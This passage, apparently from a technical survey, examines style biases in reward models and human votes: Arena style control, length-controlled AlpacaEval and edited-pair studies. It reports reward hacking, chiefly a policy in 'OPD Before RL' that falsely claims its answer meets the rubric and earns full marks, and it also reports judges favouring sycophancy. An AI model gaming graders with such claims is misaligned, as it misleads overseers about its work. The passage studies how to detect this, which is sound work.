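The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each correction. The length penalty, which Shinoda and colleagues tested for comparison, subtracts 0.001 points per character.

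| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six reward models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 | 41.9 → 29.5 |
| Reweighted pairs, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 45.2 → 17.0 |
| Causal correction, GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 | 41.0 → 38.6 |
| Causal correction, FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 39.9 |
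| Length penalty, FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 38.6 → 22.8 |

The Normal column is the best guide to how much the corrections harm the reward model, because style can't help or hurt there. No correction lowered the Normal score by more than 1.5 points. The lower Easy scores are mostly to be expected when a reward model can no longer use style as a shortcut.

Reweighting closed the gap most, but Wang and colleagues chose the weights to do well on RM-Bench. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. The new weights also caused a sharp drop on harmless requests in the safety category, which the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs.

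The causal correction kept overall accuracy but barely changed the preference for style. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. The gap on RM-Bench narrowed slightly for GRM and widened slightly for FsfairX, possibly because the correction changed about 1.7% of GRM's neurons but less than 0.1% of FsfairX's. The correction doesn't cover lists, which Shinoda and colleagues leave for future work.

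Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't confirm a correction. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) went further than most by training two policies with GRPO on a corrected reward. A judge rated one policy's answers 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 when training used the original reward. The other policy's answers scored about the same with either reward. The correction also covered features such as length and flattery, so the result isn't specific to formatting.

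Shinoda and colleagues used their corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO, then counted the features in answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Reward used to choose the pairs | Characters per answer | Bold markers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,323 | 14.8 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 |
| GRM with causal correction | 1,511 | 20.1 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 |
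| FsfairX with causal correction | 1,611 | 18.4 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 |

The causal correction removed about 17% of the bold markers that training with GRM had added, and 7% of those added with FsfairX. The length penalty removed more with both models, though it has no term for bold text. With GRM, the length penalty also raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, which shows that one feature can grow while a correction reduces another.

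Accounting for answer length explains much of the difference between the two reward models. Before DPO, the answers had 11.2 bold markers per thousand characters. After training with FsfairX they had 11.6, so nearly all of the extra bold text came from longer answers in the same style. After training with GRM they had 13.8, so the policy was also using bold text more heavily. A flag that counts bold markers per answer would fire more often in both cases, but under FsfairX it would mostly be measuring length again.

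## What votes on Chatbot Arena say about length, markdown and tone

Zhang and colleagues measured which formatting reward models prefer, but did not ask readers what they prefer. The largest public record of readers' choices comes from Chatbot Arena, the website where Zhang and colleagues got their prompts. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site hides the models' names until they have voted. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and the project later became a company called LMArena, now Arena.

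Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. The fit estimates one strength for each model, whereas a reward model gives each answer its own score. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* extended the fit to estimate how much length and markdown affect the votes.

### Adding style to the ranking formula

For an answer from model A and an answer from model B, the extended formula is:

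P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the reward model. The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. A logistic regression finds the β's and γ's that best predict the votes. Each γ therefore estimates how much a style feature adds to an answer's chances once the regression has allowed for which models wrote the two answers.

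Each z starts as a ratio:

(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

LMSYS chose a ratio because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Comparing an answer of 520 tokens with one of 500 gives a ratio of 0.02, while comparing 40 tokens with 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then normalizes the ratios to make the coefficients comparable. The post doesn't describe how, so the calculations below assume the usual method of dividing by the standard deviation.

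The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same markdown, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins with probability σ(0.249), or 56.2%. To turn this into tokens, suppose the standard deviation of the length ratio is 0.3, an invented figure:

| Lengths in tokens | Ratio | Standard deviations | Chance that the longer answer wins |
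|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 50.4% |
| 400 and 200 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 56.9% |
| 2,500 and 500 | 0.67 | 2.22 | 63.5% |

An answer twice as long as the other would win 60% of the time if the standard deviation were 0.2, and 55% of the time if it were 0.4.

The ratio is 1 whether an answer has one bold phrase or fifty, as long as the other answer has none. The markdown coefficients therefore depend heavily on whether an answer has any formatting at all. They provide little evidence about the excess formatting that a flag with a threshold of three or ten list items is meant to catch.

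### The coefficients and the ranks

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with length alone, and with markdown alone. The last row comes from a 2025 study that also included emojis and tone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only, 2024 | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only, 2024 | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
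| Length, markdown, emojis and tone, 2025 | 0.2381 | 0.0201 | 0.0290 | 0.0135 |

Length has by far the largest effect. In the full 2024 regression, a one-standard-deviation lead in lists raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to only 50.8%, and the same lead in bold text raises it to 50.5%.

Lists look more than three times as valuable when the regression leaves out length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so without a length term the regression attributes to lists the effect of whatever goes along with length. By contrast, adding markdown barely changes the length coefficient.

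Controlling for all four features moved several models in the 2024 ranking:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

(LMSYS describes Llama as rising substantially, but its rank barely moved.)

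Modest coefficients can move ranks this far because the leading models have similar scores. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 points. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* (2025) gives an example ranking without style control in which only 37 points separate second place from tenth. A model that usually writes longer answers than its rivals could gain several places from length alone.

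### Emojis and tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and five categories of tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the tones, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style. Tone is the only feature in the regression that a fixed rule can't count. The table gives the coefficients with and without length and markdown in the regression.

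| | With length and markdown | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Voters favored cheerful answers over neutral ones, but the emoji coefficient was close to zero. By contrast, Skywork-Critic chose the version with emojis in 97% of edited pairs. The difference is weaker than it looks because the model that labeled tone was given text that included the emojis. The coefficient for a very positive tone may therefore include some of the emojis' effect, and Chen and colleagues don't report a regression that includes emojis but not tone.

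The tone coefficients are hard to compare with those for length. Every answer has exactly one tone, so only differences between the tone coefficients have a clear meaning. Scaling by standard deviation also makes rare features look unimportant. If the very positive label applied to just one of the two answers in 2% of contests, its standard deviation would be about 0.14, and switching an answer to that tone would be a change of seven standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.0285 would raise that answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

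Win rates that aren't adjusted for model or length show larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of contests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the very negative answers come from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants harshness. A rule that treats warmth as a sign of flattery, or harshness as a fault, needs to depend on what the user asked for.

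Controlling for style and tone together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick is unusual because Meta had tuned this version to win votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Its drop in rank is consistent with an exploit of voters' tastes, but a model that had learned a tone people enjoy would drop in the same way.

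### Which ranking Arena shows now

The text leaderboard now uses style control by default, according to the October 28, 2026 ranking in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker. Arena made an exception for search in August 2025, returning that leaderboard to the ordinary formula because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study the difference, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, images, search and documents.

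Chen and colleagues planned to extend tone control to every category, but the current default may not include it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which describes 140,000 conversations collected from April to July 2025, lists only token and markdown counts as the data for style control. LMArena found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, but shows them only in charts.

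Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In May 2026 it added a term for the advantage that the model on the left of the screen has in some contests. Another term covers models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation.

### A second set of voters

The style effects might disappear elsewhere if they came from something unusual about Arena's visitors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard based on votes from people's ordinary conversations with a chatbot. The app interrupts to offer a second answer from another model, and users pick one, call both good or call both bad. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, and coding made up 12% of the prompts, compared with 26% in LMArena's 2025 data.

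Scale AI also used a Bradley–Terry regression, but with plain differences in token counts and markdown elements instead of ratios. It added the difference in loading time and a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation. Users preferred longer answers, more markdown and, surprisingly, longer waits. The effects go in the same direction on both sites, but their sizes can't be compared because Scale AI doesn't report the coefficients.

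In the report, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the side of the screen on which an answer appeared made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the contests that had a winner. That is well above the 63.5% in the invented example for 2,500 tokens against 500. Part of the gap may arise because Scale AI's win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer.

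Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both wrote long answers. Adjusting for markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text through its API. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a later post with more models, shows larger changes when all the controls apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from a tie for first to twelfth, and o3 rose from seventeenth to eleventh.

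### The same correction for a model judge

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with a baseline model's answers to 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge. To correct for its preference for long answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to its choices:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(difference in strength + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

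Here d is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is a length coefficient fitted separately for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being stronger on some tasks than on others. Setting d to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

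To test the correction, the researchers asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview, original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 preview, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the advantage that GPT-4 got from extra detail, but much less of Claude's. Some of the remaining advantage may be real improvement, since asking a model for more detail can change more than the length of its answer.

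The earlier figures for agreement with Chatbot Arena, 0.94 before the correction and 0.98 after, are rank correlations over 38 models. The evidence for an improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). LMSYS had not yet introduced style control, so the human ranking still reflected voters' preference for length. Correcting for the judge's length preference brought its ranking closer to this uncorrected human ranking, which suggests that the judge favored length more than the voters did.

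*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the estimate needs both long and short answers from each model. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its performance at equal length has to be extrapolated from the regression. The length buckets from 2023 had a similar problem.

### Three explanations for a positive coefficient

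Longer answers could win more often because voters like the look of them, because they contain more of what voters need, or because better models happen to write longer answers.

Arena's regression addresses much of the last explanation because it estimates a separate strength for each model. If a strong model writes long answers but would win regardless of their length, those wins should raise its estimated strength rather than the length coefficient. The length coefficient depends mainly on whether a model does better when its answers are longer relative to its opponent's.

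Andy Liu (2026) tested the same explanation differently, with 98,000 usable contests from LMArena's 2025 data. He used a regression to predict the winners from 11 features of the text, including word count, markdown, hedging and flattery, but not from which models wrote the answers. Given one winning and one losing case, the predictions ranked them correctly 65.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Among models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other, this fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. So differences in strength between models probably accounted for much of the apparent effect of length, but the features still had some predictive power. His flattery score had no significant effect.

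A figure of 58.5% is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. Two models with equal win rates can also differ greatly on a particular prompt. If one refuses a harmless request in a sentence and the other answers it in three paragraphs, the longer response will probably win, but not because of its length. Arena's regression has the same problem because it gives each model a single strength for all prompts.

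Neither analysis can separate the appeal of length from the value of the added content. For example, if two equally strong models meet 100 times and the longer answer wins 56 times, the extra text may be all filler that a few voters mistake for thoroughness. Or 12 of the longer answers may include a worked example that wins the vote, while the other 88 contests split evenly, which also gives 12 + 44 = 56 wins. The regression would give the same coefficient in both cases.

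LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is "still observational". It gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown.

The loading times on Showdown are a reason to read these coefficients with caution. A delay adds nothing to an answer, yet slower answers won more often even after adjusting for length and markdown. Scale AI suspects that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but says the regression may have missed some other difference. Slowness does not always help, since GPT-5 ranked lower on the later leaderboard the more reasoning effort it used, with or without style control.

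These explanations also affect what a style-controlled rank means. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step through which a model's behavior affects the judge's choice. Removing the effect of length also removes the effect of anything that influences the choice through length. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's extra length contained useful explanations, the correction deducted credit for them as well as for any padding. Its fall to twelfth place is an estimate of how it would rank if length, markdown and loading time gave no advantage, and is only weak evidence of how much of its text was padding.

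### Using the votes to check a flag

The votes are a reason not to assume that every flagged feature makes answers worse. People on two sites chose longer and more formatted answers more often, and on Arena this held after controlling for model strength. But the votes don't show that these features improved the answers. They are a weaker standard than the careful comparisons meant by gold preference, because a voter may not check whether the longer answer is correct.

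A coefficient also doesn't show a flag's precision, because it is an average over all contests, while precision depends on the answers the flag marks. Voters could like the first list in an answer and dislike the fifth, and the average could still be slightly positive.

The coefficients are more useful for checking whether a reward model overvalues a feature. Bradley–Terry rewards and Arena's strengths both measure log odds, so a one-point difference means the same in both. On Arena, a lead of three standard deviations in bold text added only about 0.06 points (3 × 0.019). If removing that much bold text lowered an answer's reward by 0.5 points, the reward model would be weighting it more than eight times as heavily as the voters did.

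That comparison is flawed because careless votes push all of Arena's coefficients towards zero. The ratio between two coefficients should be less affected. On Arena, bold text had about 8% of the effect of length. A developer could have the reward model choose between the same pairs of answers and run the same regression on its choices. If bold text then had half the effect of length, the reward model would be giving bold text too much weight relative to length, by the voters' standard. Testing whether bold text deserves even 8% would take experiments that change the formatting but not the words.

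## Edited pairs: whether people prefer the longer, more structured or more flattering version

Arena voters compare answers that differ in many ways at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to the randomized trials LMSYS had hoped for by editing answers to add one feature at a time and asking people which version they preferred. Zhang and colleagues made similar pairs for formatting, but only models judged them.

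The study covers length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means excessive agreement with the user. People, reward models and model judges all compared the same pairs, so the study provides the most direct evidence on how often a flagged feature improves an answer.

### Rewriting an answer twice

The obvious way to make an edited pair is to have a language model add a feature to an answer, then compare the result with the original. But the language model also makes changes that nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with movie reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it began with one. GPT-4o fixed the typos too, as in this example:

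| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel doesn't affect the score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that it lowers the score by two points.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average difference between the two rewrites is an unbiased estimate of a feature's effect on the reward, under two assumptions. The unrequested changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the feature's own effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. When the researchers applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of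 long and short answers suggested.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method. For length, it worked like this:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o makes the answer longer, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o makes the longer answer shorter, again with instructions to change nothing else.
4. People and models compare the answers from steps 2 and 3.

The paper illustrates the length edit with a question about the benefits of exercise. The short version lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version makes the same points but also recommends at least 30 minutes a day of something like jogging, replaces "stronger muscles" with "muscular fortification", and mentions cortisol. The edit adds advice and jargon as well as words. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel these changes, because lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening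 it tends to remove some, so the first assumption is doubtful for length.

The vagueness edits have a similar problem. In the published example, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a bulleted list of broad headings. A reward model that scored the vague version higher might have been rewarding the list format rather than the vagueness.

### Who judged the pairs

Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about natural language processing research.

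Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. Three people judged each pair, each choosing a version or a tie and writing a short justification. The majority vote counted as the human preference. Their instructions were to pay close attention to formatting as well as content, which may have made lists matter more than they would in ordinary use. Three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing, judged the vagueness pairs because these required technical knowledge.

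### Skew and miscalibration

Let y′ be the version of an answer with more of the feature and y the version with less. For pair i, mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers y′ and 0 otherwise. For a reward model, that means mᵢ is 1 when R(x, y′) is greater than R(x, y). In the same way, hᵢ is 1 if the majority of people preferred y′. Over N pairs, the two measures are:

skew = Σ mᵢ / N

miscalibration = Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ| / N

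Skew is how often the model chooses the version with more of the feature. The same formula with hᵢ gives the rate for people. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the majority's.

A model can match people's skew and still be wrong about every pair. If people prefer the longer version only in pairs 1 and 2 of four, and a reward model scores it higher only in pairs 3 and 4, both have a skew of 50% but miscalibration is 100%. Miscalibration is always at least as large as the gap between the two skews, so a model with low miscalibration must have a skew close to people's.

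Like the win rates in the formatting tests, neither measure takes account of how much reward the feature earns.

### What people and models chose

The reward model figures below are averages over four models trained on the Skywork preference data, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

| Feature added | People chose it | Reward models chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
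| Sycophancy | about 50% | less often than people | 40.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | at most 44% (inferred) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | above 50% |
| Vagueness | 12% to 31% (inferred) | about 61% | above 50% |

The paper shows people's rate for vagueness only in a chart. The range above follows from the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's across the five features, 20.5 points before the correction described below and 10.0 after. The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4%.

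For each feature, 85 to 98 pairs had a clear majority, and the printed rates match counts over those pairs (for example, 33.7% is 30 of 89). The margin of error for people's rates is therefore up to about ten points either way. Even with that margin, people clearly preferred the structured version, the shorter version and the version with less jargon.

These rates roughly indicate a flag's precision on edits like these. A rule that flagged the longer version would flag the one people liked less in about two thirds of pairs, while a rule that flagged the structured version would do so in only about one pair in ten.

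The reward models disagreed with people about structure in 12.6% of pairs. Always picking the structured version would have produced disagreement in only about 10%, because people chose that version so often. The result shows that rewarding lists was usually right for these questions, but not that the reward models could identify the questions for which prose was better.

It is unclear how the researchers made the structure pairs. In the appendix, the GPT-4o instruction for removing structure is word for word the same as the sycophancy instruction, which is to remove text meant to agree with the user. This is presumably a copying mistake in the paper, since that instruction would leave most lists in place.

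For jargon, the reward models' skew was close to 50%, so they did not generally score technical language higher, but they also failed to score it lower when people disliked it. A policy trained against them would have little incentive to add or avoid jargon.

Model judges differed most from people on sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did. A rule that flags agreement is therefore more likely to catch an exploit when the reward comes from one of these judges than when it comes from one of these reward models.

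The 50% figure applies to mild agreement, because GPT-4o was instructed not to be "over the top". Agreement can count for more in real preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that matching the user's beliefs was highly predictive of which answer was preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

People preferred the shorter versions in the edited pairs, but longer answers won more often in the Arena votes. The results in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, based on about 49,000 votes up to June 2026, are closer to those from the edited pairs. Longer answers did not win more often, and more flattering ones won only slightly more often.

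### How much people agreed with each other

A majority vote hides disagreement among the three raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds. The share of unanimous pairs follows from that score:

| Feature | Agreement score | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 57% |
| Structure | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 32% |
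| Sycophancy | 74.1% | 22% |
| Length | 71.9% | 16% |

If three raters each chose by coin toss, all three would agree 25% of the time, and the agreement score would be 75%. The actual raters agreed no more than that about length and sycophancy. They still leaned towards shorter answers overall, but three different people could easily have reached the opposite majority on any single length pair.

If the majority preference on every pair were random, with each version equally likely to win, any model would have a miscalibration of about 50%, however good its judgement. The 40.6% for sycophancy therefore probably reflects a good deal of disagreement among people as well as mistakes by the reward models.

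Majority voting also makes people's preferences look stronger than they are. If agreement was the same whichever version won, and every dissenting vote went to the other version rather than a tie, then about 74% of individual votes went to the structured version and about 43% to the longer one. A developer who removed this kind of extra length would please most readers, but more than two in five would have preferred the longer answer.

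### Did the preferences come from the training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and being chosen, which averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model across the five features. The average for people is a poor summary, because it combines a positive correlation for structure with negative ones for features such as length.

For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the reward model. Both correlations depend on how many tokens the edit added as well as on which version won. If every edit had added the same number of tokens, the rates in the table would give correlations of about −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the reward models. The much higher +0.67 suggests that the reward model favored the longer version most reliably when the difference in length was large.

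The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. Answers with a list were preferred over answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon were preferred over answers without it 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models turn slight tendencies like these into strong preferences.

That explanation fits structure, since the more structured answer won 65.5% of the time in the training data and 89.5% of the time with the reward models. But people had much the same preference as the reward models, so there was little to correct. The explanation doesn't fit jargon, which won slightly more than half the time in the data and slightly less than half the time with the reward models. It doesn't fit length either, because length and preference were about as weakly correlated in the training data as among the crowdworkers.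 The preference for longer answers must have another source, perhaps the language models from which developers built the reward models, or features that go along with length.

### Training reward models against the features

The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by training the four reward models further on new pairs. For each feature, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples.

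All five skews fell, but miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The last column below shows what share of the changed choices moved towards people's preference, assuming that no choice moved towards the feature.

| Feature | Change in skew, in points | Change in miscalibration, with 95% interval | Changed choices that moved towards people |
|---|---|---|---|
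| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 88% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 83% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 61% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 27% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 26% |

The structure row shows how penalizing a feature that people often want can backfire. Before the correction, the reward models chose the structured version about as often as people did, and usually in the same pairs. The new training pairs included no cases where a list was the better choice, so they could only train the reward models to choose lists less often. After training, the models chose the structured version in about 80% of pairs, down from 90%, and roughly three quarters of the changed choices went against the majority. The correction also backfired for sycophancy, where the reward models already chose the agreeable version less often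 than people did and training widened the gap.

The evidence for this downside is suggestive at best, because the intervals for length, structure and sycophancy all include zero. The intervals may be wider than necessary, since the calculation treats the results before and after training as separate samples although they come from the same pairs. Comparing the choices pair by pair could give a more precise estimate.

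A correction can also reduce a bias without removing it. The researchers trained further versions of the reward models on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. These versions scored the longer response higher in 45.2% of pairs, still well above the 33.7% in which people preferred it. The rate for responses with more jargon fell to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. The researchers didn't train a policy against the corrected rewards, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would have replaced the penalized features with others.

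The human rates are therefore a better target than zero, but only for similar questions and answers. All the pairs came from single-turn questions in English, and GPT-4o wrote both versions as instructed. A list may help answer a one-sentence question about the benefits of exercise but irritate someone halfway through a conversation about a bereavement. Reinforcement learning can also push a feature much further than a single edit does, as it did with the length of the medical answers described earlier.

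### What a request for concision takes away

People usually preferred the shorter version when GPT-4o was instructed to keep everything else the same. A policy that learns to write less without such instructions may leave out something useful. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests what else changes when a model has to be brief.

Three small or medium-sized models replied to the opening messages of 200 conversations. Half of the messages asked for help with a task, and half were everyday remarks such as "Excuse me. Is this seat taken?" Each model replied first with no instruction about style, then with an instruction to have one of 12 qualities, such as being concise, expert or helpful. Another model, Qwen3-8B, compared the styled and unstyled replies on each of the 12 qualities.

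Replies written to be concise won only 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Replies written under an instruction to be efficient were also shorter but won more often, with 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness.

The researchers then tried to restore the expertise. They used steering, which adds a direction associated with expertise to the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model's replies beat the unstyled ones.

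| Instruction | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Be expert | 47.9% | 70.9% |
| Be concise and expert | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Be concise, with steering towards expertise | 36.7% | 66.0% |

Adding a request for concision to the request for expertise barely changed the result. Cho and colleagues suggest that sounding expert requires a certain minimum length.

The judge may have created part of this conflict. No people rated the replies, and Qwen3-8B had to choose one each time, even if the two were equally good. If it treats length as a sign of expertise, it will rate short replies as less expert even when they contain everything the reader needs. Expertise also matters little in some replies, such as one about whether a seat is taken. The experiment shows that concision lowers this model's ratings of expertise and helpfulness, but not how it affects readers.

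Some human evidence suggests that the loss can be real. In the 2024 study of information mass described earlier, people rarely preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the benchmark's standard ones. GPT-4 wrote those concise answers from scratch, so they could leave out more than a careful edit would. A length penalty during training also doesn't specify what to leave out, so its effects may resemble those of the instruction to be concise more than those of the edited pairs.

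## Phrases that praise the user or the answer itself

In the edited pairs, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and a cheerful tone won slightly more votes on Chatbot Arena, so praise for the user is sometimes welcome. A policy can also praise its own answer by calling it complete, accurate or well organized. These claims do little for a reader, but a judge grading against a rubric may count them as evidence.

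Praise of the user and praise of the answer both tend to use stock wording, so a phrase list can find many cases. The best measurement of how much reward these phrases earn covers self-praise.

### Claims of meeting the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, keyword and phrase matching flagged 75.2% of a science policy's answers after 600 training steps. Regrading those answers cut the policy's mean score from 0.830 to 0.404.

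One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a rule about minimum separation. The policy named the steps without carrying them out, then claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A policy from the paper's preferred method wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

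The flag looks for explicit mentions of the rubric and for phrases about the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. The paper describes these phrases but doesn't list them, so other developers can't reproduce the 75.2% exactly. After the flag selects an answer, the score changes in three steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, the judge used in training, grades the answer again, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each content criterion.
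2. The researchers remove the credit if the quotation is missing, is only a heading, or merely calls for content without providing it.
3. They add up the remaining points with the original weights.

A question from the dataset shows how this works. It asks how the pH of water depends on temperature, and three of its criteria are in the table below. Suppose a policy gives this invented answer:

The pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7.

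| Criterion | Points | First grading | Regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7 | 10 | Met | Met |
| Auto-ionization of water absorbs heat | 9 | Met | Not met |
| pH values should be reported with the temperature | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 23 | 23/23 = 1.00 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

In the actual run, the new instructions alone lowered the mean score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it further to 0.404. The instructions therefore accounted for about 96% of the drop, although the model was the same one that had originally accepted the claims. It could distinguish many of them from real content once its instructions mentioned the difference.

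The phrase rule only selected answers for a second grading, which set their scores. Flagged answers lost 0.57 points on average, but many must have contained something useful, for which a rule that scored them all zero would have given no credit. The unflagged answers made up 24.8% of the total and could score at most 1, so they contributed at most 0.248 to the regraded mean of 0.404. The flagged answers contributed the rest, so they averaged at least 0.21 points each.

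A match also meant less in the run with the paper's preferred method, where regrading took off roughly 0.3 points per flagged answer.

Some of the loss could come from stricter grading in general, since an honest answer might also lose points when the judge has to find a quotation for every criterion. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers with the same instructions would show how large this effect is.

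### How much of the gain was real?

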